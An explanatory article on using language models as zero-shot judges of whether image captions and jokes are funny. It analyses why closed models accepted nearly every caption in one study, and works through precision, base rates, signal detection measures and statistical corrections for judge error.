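# Language models as zero-shot judges of humour: why they call most items funny and what that does to precision

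## What does it mean to ask a language model whether something is funny?

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to an instruction. People mostly use these models to draft, summarise or converse, but developers also paste in an essay, a translation or a joke, ask whether it is any good, and treat the reply as a judgement. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and they have applied it to humour since at least *Crowd Score* (2022), which described a way of collecting votes on jokes from language models and compared the totals with people's ratings.

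A zero-shot judge is a language model that decides whether something is funny from an instruction alone, without labelled examples of funny and unfunny jokes or training on the task. Any standard of funniness its answers reflect comes from its general training and the wording of the question.

Asking a language model whether something is funny is attractive because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) gathered twenty opinions on each of 10,000 short texts for a humour detection contest, and had to throw out and replace 301 of 2,364 annotation sessions. *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022) employed ten full-time annotators and ran three pilot rounds to label 1,999 texts. A prompt to a language model takes minutes to write and needs no labelled data. According to *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova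 and colleagues, 2026), a developer with no annotation budget usually has a model score every candidate text and keeps the top fraction. A developer can do the same with jokes by generating a hundred captions, asking a model which are funny, and discarding the rest.

Anyone can use a closed model only through its developer's service. With an open-weight model, other people can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, then run the model on their own machines and train it further.

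### Yes or no, a score, or a choice between two

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language models as judges, represents judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. The judge can return a label or a score when given one candidate at a time, and can pick the better one when given two.

The yes/no label is the simplest to use. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives a typical template from another task: "Is the sentence supported by the article? Answer 'Yes' or 'No'." For humour, the developer substitutes "Is this caption funny?" and keeps whatever gets a yes. The answer depends both on the judge's estimate of how funny the caption is and on the threshold that estimate must reach for a yes. Signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, separates the two. The label also doesn't rank the accepted items.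 Gondara and colleagues tested this on 15,406 answers to ordinary requests (not jokes), with roughly four competing answers per request. Under an accept/reject verdict, the top place was tied for 77 to 78 per cent of requests, so a developer who wanted the single best answer would usually have had to choose at random among the tied ones.

Asking the model for a score, say from 0 to 100, only partly solves this problem. The three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested gave multiples of five for between 75 and 99.6 per cent of their scores, and the whole scale was equivalent to only about 7 to 12 equally used levels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, a closed model from OpenAI, which used about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to both items in 67 per cent of pairs. Somebody also still has to decide which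 score counts as funny.

In the paired format, the judge sees two jokes and says which is funnier. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, build a leaderboard this way by running a tournament between jokes from different models. Because the judge only compares jokes, it needs no threshold for what counts as funny and cannot approve them all. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows with the square of the number of jokes. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. When Gondara and colleagues gave one model, Nemotron, two copies of the same answer, it called a tie only 42 per cent of the time and otherwise tended to choose the first copy. Running each pair in both orders helps with this bias, but the result still doesn't show whether either joke is funny,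 since the judge can prefer one of two unfunny jokes.

### Intention, device and amusement

Take a photograph of a dog asleep across a laptop keyboard, with the invented caption "Working from bone."

"Is this humorous?" could mean that the writer intended a joke, that the text contains a recognisable comic device, or that people find it funny. A caption with a pun on "working from home" obviously meets the first two criteria, but if it were shown to five colleagues, perhaps one would smile. A judge that answers yes is right about the intention and the pun but wrong about the audience.

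Sun and colleagues' collection records whether each text is a pun, whether annotators thought it was intended as a joke, and how funny they found it. Of its 1,999 texts, 1,908 are puns, and 1,449 were judged by a majority of annotators to be intended as jokes. The second number is probably lower partly because annotators who did not understand a text skipped the later questions. The average funniness was 1.68 on a scale from 1, "very not funny", to 5. The annotators' instructions include an example of a failed joke: "These are my parents, said Einstein relatively." Annotators were told to count failed attempts at humour as jokes, so this example counts as a joke but scores 1 for funniness.

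People agree far more on whether a text is meant to be funny than on how funny it is. In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers whether a tweet was intended to be humorous and, if so, how funny it was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was 0.57 for intention and 0.16 for funniness. Meaney and colleagues, who also asked about intention first, got 0.74 and 0.12. So a judge of intention has a fairly firm standard to meet, while funniness is defined by people who hardly agree about it.

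The wording of the question affects people's answers too. An earlier version of the Spanish project let volunteers mark a tweet as not humorous or give it stars, and agreement on humorous versus not humorous was only 0.37. Castro and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to asking explicitly about intention, which stopped people from marking bad jokes as "not humorous". Meaney and colleagues found that instructions alone did not always prevent this. They planted conventional jokes in every batch and rejected annotators who called fewer than 60 per cent of them humorous, reasoning that these people must have been reporting their own amusement. The 301 sessions were rejected on this basis, though some of those annotators may have been careless, which could produce the same low scores.

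Other projects do not separate the questions. In *HUMORCHAIN*, a system for writing funny image captions, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) told annotators to mark a caption as humorous if it was amusing, used a comic logic such as exaggeration or reversal, or resembled a natural human joke. Annotators were to mark it "not humorous" if it was purely descriptive, incoherent or awkward. The guidelines also made the annotator's genuine impression the main criterion, which makes the label closer to a measure of amusement. Still, an annotator could follow the guidelines and mark "Working from bone" either way.

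### How votes become a label

People disagree about what is funny, so researchers ask several of them and apply a rule to combine their answers into one human label, "funny" or "not funny". They then score a judge against that label. Majority voting is common for subjective labels, as *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) notes, but researchers also use other rules, and the choice changes the results considerably.

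One text in Sun and colleagues' collection reads "Be True to your teeth, or they will be false to you." Two of five annotators took it for a joke, so under the collection's majority rule it is not one. It would also fail under the rules of HAHA, a Spanish contest in humour detection, where a humorous tweet needed at least three votes. Zhang and colleagues would count it as humorous, because they required only two votes out of five, a threshold they call lenient and chose to keep a variety of humour. *Is This a Joke?* (Castro, Cubero and colleagues, 2017), the earlier Spanish project, counted a tweet as humorous at 60 per cent of votes or more, as not humorous at 30 per cent or less, and as "doubtful" in between. With 40 per cent of votes, the text would have been doubtful and therefore left out of the project's data.

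The share of items that the human labels call funny is the base rate. Going from two votes to three lowers it by exactly the share of items that received two votes, and this can be a lot. Suppose that each of five annotators finds any given caption funny with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The share of captions with at least two votes is

1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.47,

while the share with at least three is about 0.16. The captions and the annotators are the same, and the base rate has dropped by two thirds. Real votes are not independent (a good caption tends to win several people at once), so the drop in practice is usually smaller. But a base rate always belongs to a particular question and a particular cut-off. The 62 per cent of texts that Meaney and colleagues labelled humorous, by a majority of twenty votes on intention with ties counted as yes, cannot be set beside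 a figure from two votes in five on amusement.

### Scoring the judge

Each item has a human label and a verdict from the judge, which gives four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table showing how many items had each outcome. Here is an invented one for 100 jokes.

| | People: funny | People: not funny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: funny | 36 true positives | 44 false positives | 80 |
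| Judge: not funny | 4 false negatives | 16 true negatives | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

"Positive" just means that the judge said "funny", and "true" that the human label matches. Five rates come out of the table.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all items that people call funny | 40/100 = 40% |
| Positive rate | share of all items that the judge calls funny | 80/100 = 80% |
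| Precision | of the items the judge calls funny, the share that people also call funny | 36/80 = 45% |
| True positive rate, or recall | of the items people call funny, the share the judge calls funny | 36/40 = 90% |
| False positive rate | of the items people call not funny, the share the judge calls funny | 44/60 = 73% |

Precision and the true positive rate are easy to confuse because both have the same 36 jokes in the numerator, but they matter to different people. A comedian who worries that the judge will reject her good jokes cares about the true positive rate, and 90 per cent should please her. A reader who sees only the jokes the judge accepted cares about precision, and more than half of those jokes won't be funny to him. He would have done nearly as well with no judge, since 40 per cent of the original jokes were funny.

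When the positive rate is well above the base rate, as 80 is above 40 here, the judge is over-predicting. Not all automatic humour detectors err in this direction. Castro and colleagues, in *Is This a Joke?*, trained a conventional classifier on their labelled tweets and tested it on 7,193 others. It produced 842 true positives, 165 false positives, 381 false negatives and 5,805 true negatives. Its precision was therefore 84 per cent and its true positive rate 69 per cent. Its positive rate was 14 per cent against a base rate of 17, so it under-predicted slightly. Its task was also easier than the invented judge's, because the non-humorous tweets came from accounts that posted news, reflections and curious facts, and telling a joke from a news item is much easier than telling a good joke from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues tried three closed models on captions that were all attempts at humour,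 and found heavy over-prediction in each.

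## What happened when three closed models judged funny captions?

Zhang and colleagues tested the closed models as a side experiment. Their main project was the caption writer HUMORCHAIN, which needed a component to catch weak captions and send them back for rewriting. They trained a small open-weight model to do this, then checked whether a larger model could do it without that training. The paper came out in November 2025, and they presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

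### Where the captions and labels came from

To write each caption, GPT-5 first described the picture, rated the scene as common, plausible, rare or implausible, and noted whether anything in it was incongruous. It then followed one of four recipes, depending on the picture: give a voice to the strangest thing in the scene, write something ironic, compare a facial expression to a familiar human reaction, or compare an object to a state of mind. One example in its instructions is the caption "Chips taste better than fish" for a seagull standing in a convenience store with a bag of chips. Zhang and colleagues counted the recipes in a quarter of their generated captions and found that each accounted for between 21 and 29 per cent of that sample.

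Every caption was an attempt at a joke, and some were poor. For one picture, the paper lists "License to Nerd" and "Bond? No, Bob." among the failures, while the human-written caption was "I got it as a memento of my resignation!" Zhang and colleagues blame such failures on picture descriptions that missed the context and on pictures with nothing odd to joke about. "License to Nerd" still has a film reference and a twist, so the judges had to tell good jokes from bad ones.

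A caption was labelled funny if at least two of five volunteers voted it "humorous", so a "not humorous" label means that at least four voted against it. The full collection has 5,320 image-caption pairs, of which 2,511 (47 per cent) were labelled funny. Zhang and colleagues used 5,054 pairs for training and kept the other 266 for testing as a validation set. In the validation set, 120 captions were labelled funny and 146 were not, so the base rate of funny captions was 45 per cent.

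The three closed models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each received an image with its caption and returned 1 for humorous or 0 for not humorous. The fourth judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, is an open-weight model with about four billion parameters that had been trained on the 5,054 labelled pairs.

### The verdicts

The table gives the four counts for each judge, with the positive rate and precision that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy, calculated from the counts, is the share of all 266 verdicts that match the human label. The last two rows show imaginary judges that give the same answer every time.

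| Judge | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives | Positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 119 | 9 | 137 | 1 | 96.2% | 0.465 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 23 | 123 | 9 | 87.9% | 0.474 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 116 | 10 | 136 | 4 | 94.7% | 0.460 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 65 | 114 | 32 | 55 | 36.5% | 0.670 | 67% |
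| Always "funny" | 120 | 0 | 146 | 0 | 100% | 0.451 | 45% |
| Always "not funny" | 0 | 146 | 0 | 120 | 0% | none | 55% |

Gemini accepted 256 of the 266 captions. It missed only one of the captions that people found funny, but accepted 137 of the 146 that at least four people in five had rejected. Its true positive rate was 99 per cent and its false positive rate 94 per cent. Claude's rates were 97 and 93 per cent, and GPT-4.1's were 92.5 and 84. People had labelled more than half of the captions each model accepted as not funny.

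The models rejected very few captions, but their rejections matched the human labels more often than their acceptances did. Nine of Gemini's ten rejections matched, as did 23 of GPT-4.1's 32 and 10 of Claude's 14. The same number of random rejections would have done this well about 2 per cent of the time for Gemini, 3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 16 per cent for Claude. So at least two of the models probably have some ability to recognise an unfunny caption.

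Zhang and colleagues conclude that "closed-source LLMs tend to overestimate humor, resulting in low precision". They add that using a larger or closed model in the system would not effectively improve its output. The first claim fairly describes these three models, but the second is broader than the data, which cover only those models and one way of asking. The table also can't show that the models were lenient because they were closed, especially since Qwen had a precision of only 0.523 before training.

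The accuracy figures look even worse than the precision figures, since all three closed models scored below the imaginary judge that calls every caption "not funny". GPT-4.1 got 12 fewer captions right than that judge, Gemini 18 fewer and Claude 20 fewer, but gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The comparison also depends on the base rate. If the set had contained 146 funny captions and 120 unfunny ones, the imaginary judge would have scored 45 per cent, and the closed models would very likely have beaten it.

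Because the models call nearly every caption funny, a judge that always answers "funny" is a more natural comparison. GPT-4.1 beat it by 14 captions out of 266, Gemini by 8 and Claude by 6. These gains are small, given that the models had the picture, the caption and a long set of instructions.

The trained Qwen model judged 179 captions correctly, 45 more than GPT-4.1, because it was much stricter. But it also rejected 55 of the 120 captions that people had found funny. These rejections are tolerable for HUMORCHAIN, because GPT-5 can write another caption. They would matter more to someone judging jokes that people had already written.

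Qwen also had advantages over the closed models. It was trained on thousands of captions from the same pipeline, with labels collected in the same way, while the closed models had no labelled examples to show where the annotators would draw the line. It also produced a probability, which let Zhang and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.66 for acceptance, whereas the closed models gave only a yes or no. The paper describes a training set and a validation set but no separate test set. If the researchers chose the cut-off using the 266 validation captions, Qwen's results are somewhat inflated. The pipeline also wrote several captions per image, so the same picture may appear in both sets, which would also inflate Qwen's results.

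This doesn't affect the closed models' own numbers, but it means that the gap between 0.67 and 0.47 measures the value of training on this particular task. The gap is weak evidence of which model judges humour better in general.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The precision figures are rough because there were only 266 captions. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is about six percentage points either way for each closed model, and about nine for Qwen, which accepted far fewer captions. The three closed models' precision figures are therefore too close to tell apart. GPT-4.1 probably does have a lower positive rate than the other two, since it accepted 18 fewer captions than Claude and 22 fewer than Gemini.

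The over-prediction is much too large to be an accident of sampling. Zhang and colleagues report one set of verdicts per model, and because the models' output is partly random, a second run would probably change some answers. But 136 of Gemini's verdicts would have to change from yes to no to bring its positive rate down to the base rate, and 114 of GPT-4.1's would have to change to do the same.

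The vote rule is more questionable, because a caption could count as funny even though three of the five annotators disliked it. The rule favours the models. Requiring three votes could turn some of their true positives into false positives but never the reverse, so their precision would fall or stay the same.

The models called captions humorous far more often than the annotators did on average, even allowing for individual votes that the labelling rule hides. Each unfunny caption received at most one "humorous" vote. Even if all 120 funny captions had received all five votes, the annotators would have voted "humorous" only 746 times out of 1,330, or 56 per cent of the time. The true figure must be lower, because some funny captions surely received only two or three votes. Even this maximum is more than 30 points below the rate for GPT-4.1, the strictest of the closed models. On the captions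 labelled not funny, the annotators voted "humorous" at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the models. One unusually generous annotator could still have come close to the models' rates.

Even so, the labels are noisy, which limits how closely any judge in the table can match them. The difference between one vote and two decides whether a caption counts as funny, and Meaney and colleagues' contest data showed how little people agree about funniness. A second panel of five would almost certainly relabel some of the 266 captions. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system favours captions with broad appeal and does not model individual tastes.

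It is less clear how far the result applies to other jokes. All the captions came from one pipeline, whose instructions gave three to eight words as the preferred length, and the share of funny captions depends heavily on who or what writes them. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had people rate single captions from several systems as humorous (1) or not (0). The average was 0.195 for CLoT, an earlier system for creative humour, 0.412 for a plain zero-shot prompt, and 0.810 for the complete HUMORCHAIN system, with its trained judge in place. The precision figures depend on the base rate of 45 per cent, which was measured on one batch of captions.

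The counts show no sign that GPT-4.1 favoured GPT-5's captions, though the two models come from the same developer and the style may have been familiar. GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three closed models. However, the test included only one writer, so it can't properly measure such a preference.

Some of the false positives may come from misreading the picture, since a judge has to understand the image before it can tell whether a caption suits it. For example, a model could accept an ironic caption because it missed the detail that makes the irony fail. The experiment included no written jokes, which don't have this problem, so it can't show whether the same models would have been as lenient with them.

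The study also used only one judge prompt. Under the wording printed in the paper, the model was to accept a caption if any one of several comic devices created a humorous effect. This is an easy test for captions that GPT-5 wrote to include such devices.

Finally, all three closed models are older than GPT-5, which wrote the captions. The Claude version dates from October 2024 and the other two from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also their developers' faster, low-cost versions. GPT-4.1, which was not a low-cost version, had the lowest positive rate. This is compatible with stronger models being more selective, but one model is very weak evidence for that, and even GPT-4.1 accepted nearly nine captions in ten.

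### Newer models

A search found no 2026 repetition of the experiment with newer models. Several papers from that year are similar, but each differs from the experiment in a way that matters here.

*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on visual humour and runs eleven models on existing tests. One test, HumorDB, asks whether an image is humorous, yes or no. The models' accuracy ranged from 51 per cent for Gemma-4-31B to 75 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, against 85 per cent for people. Larger models weren't always more accurate, as the 8-billion-weight version of InternVL3.5 scored 73 per cent and the 38-billion version only 52. GPT-4o, the only closed model tested, scored 60 per cent and is older than all three closed models in the caption experiment. The paper reports only accuracy for this test. A model could score 60 per cent by accepting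 too many images, rejecting too many, or making both errors about equally often, so we can't tell from these figures whether newer models still call too many items funny.

*Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning* (2026) reports a test of three more recent closed models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task much closer to the original. The researchers used 400 images, each with a better and a worse caption. The better captions were human-written references from the dataset, and the worse ones were mostly poor outputs from other systems. The gap in quality was wide in half of the pairs and narrow in the other half. GPT-5.1 matched the preset labels most often, and the researchers used it for 80 per cent of their scoring. But the paired format hides any tendency to answer yes, so GPT-5.1 might still call both captions funny if asked about them separately.

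*AHA-Memes* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash used the label "Humor" too often when sorting Arabic memes by type, and that GPT-5 was more cautious. This is the only direct hint about whether newer models tend to call things funny, and it comes from a different task than judging captions.

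## Why does precision fall to the share of items that were funny anyway?

The three closed models had precisions between 0.460 and 0.474, barely above 0.451, the share of the captions that people had found funny. Precision is close to this base rate whenever a model labels funny and unfunny items as funny at almost the same rate, which is almost unavoidable when it labels nearly everything as funny.

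Write b for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. Funny captions make up a share b of the set and the judge accepts a share T of them, so captions that are both funny and accepted make up bT of the whole set. Unfunny captions make up 1 − b, and the judge accepts a share F of those, which adds (1 − b)F. Precision is the funny part of everything the judge accepts:

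precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

If T and F are equal, they cancel and precision equals b. This holds whether the judge accepts 90 per cent of both the good jokes and the bad ones or 10 per cent of both. On average, the captions it keeps contain the same mix of good and bad jokes as the full set, as a random sample would.

GPT-4.1 accepted 111 of the 120 funny captions and 123 of the 146 unfunny ones, so T is 0.925 and F is 0.842. Its precision is 0.417 / (0.417 + 0.462) = 0.474. The trained Qwen model, which Zhang and colleagues call their discriminator, has a lower T, 0.542, and a much lower F, 0.219. Its precision is higher, 0.244 / (0.244 + 0.120) = 0.670, because its two rates are farther apart.

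A very lenient judge can't raise its precision much by accepting more of the funny items, because T is already close to its maximum of 1. Gemini accepted 137 unfunny captions. If it had also accepted all 120 funny ones, its precision would have been 120/257, or 0.467, compared with its actual score of 0.465. The equivalent maximum for GPT-4.1 is 0.494.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the judge answers, the odds that a caption is funny are b to 1 − b, here 120 to 146. A "yes" multiplies those odds by T/F, which is 1.04 for Claude, 1.06 for Gemini, 1.10 for GPT-4.1 and 2.47 for the trained Qwen model. A "no" multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F), which is 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for Gemini, though Gemini's figure comes from only ten rejections.

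### The same judges on other sets of jokes

The formula for precision includes the base rate, so precision changes when the mix of jokes changes, even if the judge behaves the same way. The table keeps each judge's T and F fixed and varies only the base rate.

| Judge | 10% funny | 45% funny (the caption data) | 80% funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
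| Always "funny" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Suppose one team reports a precision of 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and another reports 0.67 for the trained Qwen model. If 80 per cent of the jokes in the first team's set were funny, that team has learned almost nothing from GPT-4.1's verdicts, despite the higher precision. Base rates can differ widely, and in Zhang and colleagues' ratings they were 20 per cent for CLoT and 81 per cent for HUMORCHAIN.

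For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make a general case against choosing judges by their precision. They also warn against the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall but ignores true negatives. On the caption data, F1 ranks the trained Qwen model last at 0.60, behind Gemini at 0.63 and an imaginary judge that always answers "funny" at 0.62. This ranking is misleading because nearly all of Qwen's advantage lies in the 114 unfunny captions it correctly rejected, which F1 doesn't count. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of T and 1 − F. It is 0.66 for the trained Qwen model, between 0.52 and 0.54 for the closed models, and 0.50 for any judge that always gives the same answer.

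T and F don't depend on the base rate itself, but they can change with the jokes. If a batch had a base rate of 10 per cent because most of its captions merely described the picture, GPT-4.1 might reject many of those captions, which would put its F below 0.842 and its precision above 0.11. If the unfunny 90 per cent were instead polished puns, F could be higher than 0.842. The 10 and 80 per cent columns are therefore only illustrations. Anyone who wants to know a judge's precision on a new set has to get people to label some of it.

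### Sensitivity and criterion

T and F each depend on how well the judge separates funny captions from unfunny ones and on how readily it labels captions funny. Signal detection theory gives separate estimates of these two factors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of radiologists who sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem.

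Applied to humour, the theory assumes that each caption gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is funny, and that the judge answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Funny captions give more evidence on average than unfunny ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the evidence in the two groups follows normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A judge that can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages, and a negative c means that the judge is biased towards yes.

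Both come from T and F:

d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, and about 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above it, so z(0.84) is about 1. For GPT-4.1, z(0.925) is 1.440 and z(0.842) is 1.005, so d′ is about 0.43 and c is −1.22.

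| Judge | T | F | d′ (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.85 (0.07 to 1.64) | −1.97 (−2.36 to −1.58) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.925 | 0.842 | 0.43 (0.02 to 0.85) | −1.22 (−1.43 to −1.02) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.967 | 0.932 | 0.35 (−0.19 to 0.88) | −1.66 (−1.93 to −1.39) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 0.542 | 0.219 | 0.88 (0.56 to 1.20) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |

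The intervals use the standard large-sample approximation, which is rough for Gemini because it missed only one caption. The criteria clearly differ, since all three closed models lean strongly towards yes and the trained Qwen model leans slightly towards no. The sensitivities are much harder to tell apart. Qwen's is probably higher than GPT-4.1's and Claude's, but the intervals overlap, and Claude's interval includes zero.

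None of the four judges is very sensitive. If the theory's assumptions hold, a judge with a d′ of 0.88, given one funny and one unfunny caption, would pick the funny one about 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's d′ corresponds to 62 per cent.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much of the precision gap between GPT-4.1 and the trained Qwen model comes from leniency. If GPT-4.1 kept its sensitivity but were as strict as the Qwen model, its precision on these captions would rise from 0.47 to about 0.56. If the Qwen model were as lenient as GPT-4.1, its precision would fall from 0.67 to about 0.50. The first change would close a little under half of the gap and the second would close most of it, so leniency explains a good deal of it, but the share depends on which model is adjusted.

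### Why Gemini looks as sensitive as the trained model

Gemini was the most lenient judge, yet its d′ of 0.85 nearly equals the 0.88 of a Qwen model trained on about 5,000 labelled captions. Gemini's acceptance rates for funny and unfunny items are only five percentage points apart, compared with 32 points for the trained Qwen model.

This happens because d′ measures distance along the normal curve, and the curve is thin at its ends. Going from 94 to 99 per cent covers about the same distance as going from 22 to 54 per cent. Gemini rejected only ten captions and was right about nine of them. Under the theory, this implies that Gemini can recognise at least the worst captions and would separate the rest about as well if it were stricter.

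That inference rests on only ten rejections. If Gemini had missed two funny captions instead of one, its d′ would be 0.59. With three misses it would be 0.42, slightly below GPT-4.1's. With no misses the formula gives infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction for extreme rates, which adds half a case to each count of yes answers and one case to each total. This correction lowers Gemini's d′ to 0.73. The number of correct rejections also matters. With six instead of nine, d′ would be 0.66, and with twelve it would be 1.00.

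The assumption that both curves are equally wide is just as important, but yes/no answers can't test it. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a test requires ratings. There is some reason to doubt the assumption for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave trivia questions to three open-weight models and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. This evidence was 0.52 to 0.84 times as spread out for wrong answers as for correct ones.

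One version of d′ allows for unequal widths. If the ratio for captions were 0.8, with the funny ones more spread out, Gemini's sensitivity would be 0.41 and the trained Qwen model's would be 0.95. At 0.6, Gemini's would be slightly below zero and Qwen's about 1.02. Trivia is very different from jokes, and the true ratio for captions might even be above 1, which would raise Gemini's figure. But the similarity in sensitivity between Gemini and the trained model depends on an assumption about the widths that can't be checked with these data, while the difference in their acceptance rates does not depend on that assumption.

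### What a single threshold leaves out

Each closed model gave one yes or no per caption, so each has only one pair of T and F values. If asked for ratings, GPT-4.1 might have ranked most of the funny captions it accepted above most of the unfunny ones. Or it may have already rejected the few captions it could recognise as bad, and would have ranked the rest no better than chance. The published counts fit both possibilities. Making the model stricter would raise precision in the first case but not in the second.

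A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve would distinguish them. To draw one, a researcher asks the judge to rate each item, say from 1 to 6, then counts only a 6 as a yes and works out T and F. The researcher repeats this with 5 or above as a yes, then 4 or above, and so on down to 2 or above, and plots T against F for each of the five cutoffs. A judge with no sensitivity produces a diagonal line where T equals F, and a good judge's curve lies well above it.

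The area under the curve measures sensitivity across all thresholds, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the share of funny-unfunny pairs in which the judge would rate the funny caption higher. The curve's shape shows whether the evidence is equally spread for funny and unfunny captions, so a researcher wouldn't have to assume it. Each point on the curve gives the share of funny captions a developer would miss at that threshold and, combined with the base rate, the precision they would get.

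Zhang and colleagues could have drawn such a curve from the trained Qwen model's probabilities, but they report its counts at only one cut-off. For a closed model, the ratings would have to come from a prompt. Language models tend to reuse a few round numbers when they give scores, so the curve might have only a handful of useful points, though even three or four would be much more informative than one.

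### Correcting the percentage judged funny

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know which captions are funny, only how many. To compare two caption writers, for example, one could have a judge label a thousand captions from each and report the percentage judged funny. If x is the true share of funny captions, Collot and colleagues give the share that the judge will accept as

p = Tx + F(1 − x)

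For GPT-4.1, this works out at 84.2 per cent for a writer who is never funny and 92.5 per cent for one who always is. Everyone else falls in between. A writer who improved from 40 to 60 per cent funny would gain less than two percentage points, because the true difference is multiplied by T − F, which statisticians call Youden's J.

Solving the equation for x gives a correction:

x = (p − F) / (T − F)

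Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A developer has people label a sample of items, compares their labels with the judge's to estimate T and F, and then applies the formula to the percentage of items the judge calls funny in a larger unlabelled set. This gives an estimate of the overall share of funny items, but doesn't show which of the accepted captions are funny.

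GPT-4.1's divisor is 0.925 − 0.842, or about 0.083, and dividing by it multiplies any error in p by about 12. If GPT-4.1 accepts 88 per cent of a new batch, the corrected estimate is that 45 per cent of the items are funny. The estimate falls to 21 per cent if it accepts 86 per cent, and rises to 70 per cent if it accepts 90. In a batch of 500 captions, chance alone could easily move the acceptance rate by two points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that small errors become large ones at a divisor of about 0.44, which is more than five times GPT-4.1's.

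A bigger batch helps only up to a point, because T and F are estimates too. If GPT-4.1 judged an unlimited number of new captions and accepted exactly 88 per cent of them, Lee and colleagues' variance formula, with T and F estimated from the 266 labelled captions, would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0 to 92 per cent for the share that are funny. For the trained Qwen model, whose divisor is 0.32, accepting 36.5 per cent of an unlimited batch would give an interval of about 28 to 62 per cent.

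A developer with 266 human labels would do better to use them on a random sample of the new captions and ignore GPT-4.1, which would give a margin of error of about six points either way. Lee and colleagues show that for the correction to beat this simpler approach, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item has to be right about 85 per cent of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

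Another correction, prediction-powered inference, avoids the division by subtracting the average gap between the judge and the human labels in the labelled sample from the judge's percentage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. They also study a tuned version that gives a weak judge less weight. By their formulas, adding unlimited GPT-4.1 verdicts to 266 human labels would improve the estimate about as much as adding four more human labels. Unlimited verdicts from the trained Qwen model would improve it about as much as 33 more.

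Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled sample and the new items come from the same source. When the base rate changes, the untuned method can be far off. GPT-4.1 overestimated the percentage of funny items by 43 points on the labelled captions. If 80 per cent of a new batch were funny, it would call about 91 per cent funny, and subtracting 43 points would give an estimate of 48 per cent. The Rogan-Gladen formula would give 80 per cent, apart from sampling error. Lee and colleagues confirm this advantage in simulations, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* found an average bias below 0.007 when the base rate shifted.

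However, that advantage depends on T and F staying the same on the new items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which they didn't. Mistral Large marked biology answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and its T − F was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was about five points more accurate, but correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. Someone who used GPT-4.1's error rates on HUMORCHAIN's captions to correct its verdicts on another writer's jokes could be misled in the same way. Fiedler recommends checking T − F separately for each system being compared, which for jokes means collecting new human labels for every writer.

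## Do models recognise failed jokes, or only the form of a joke?

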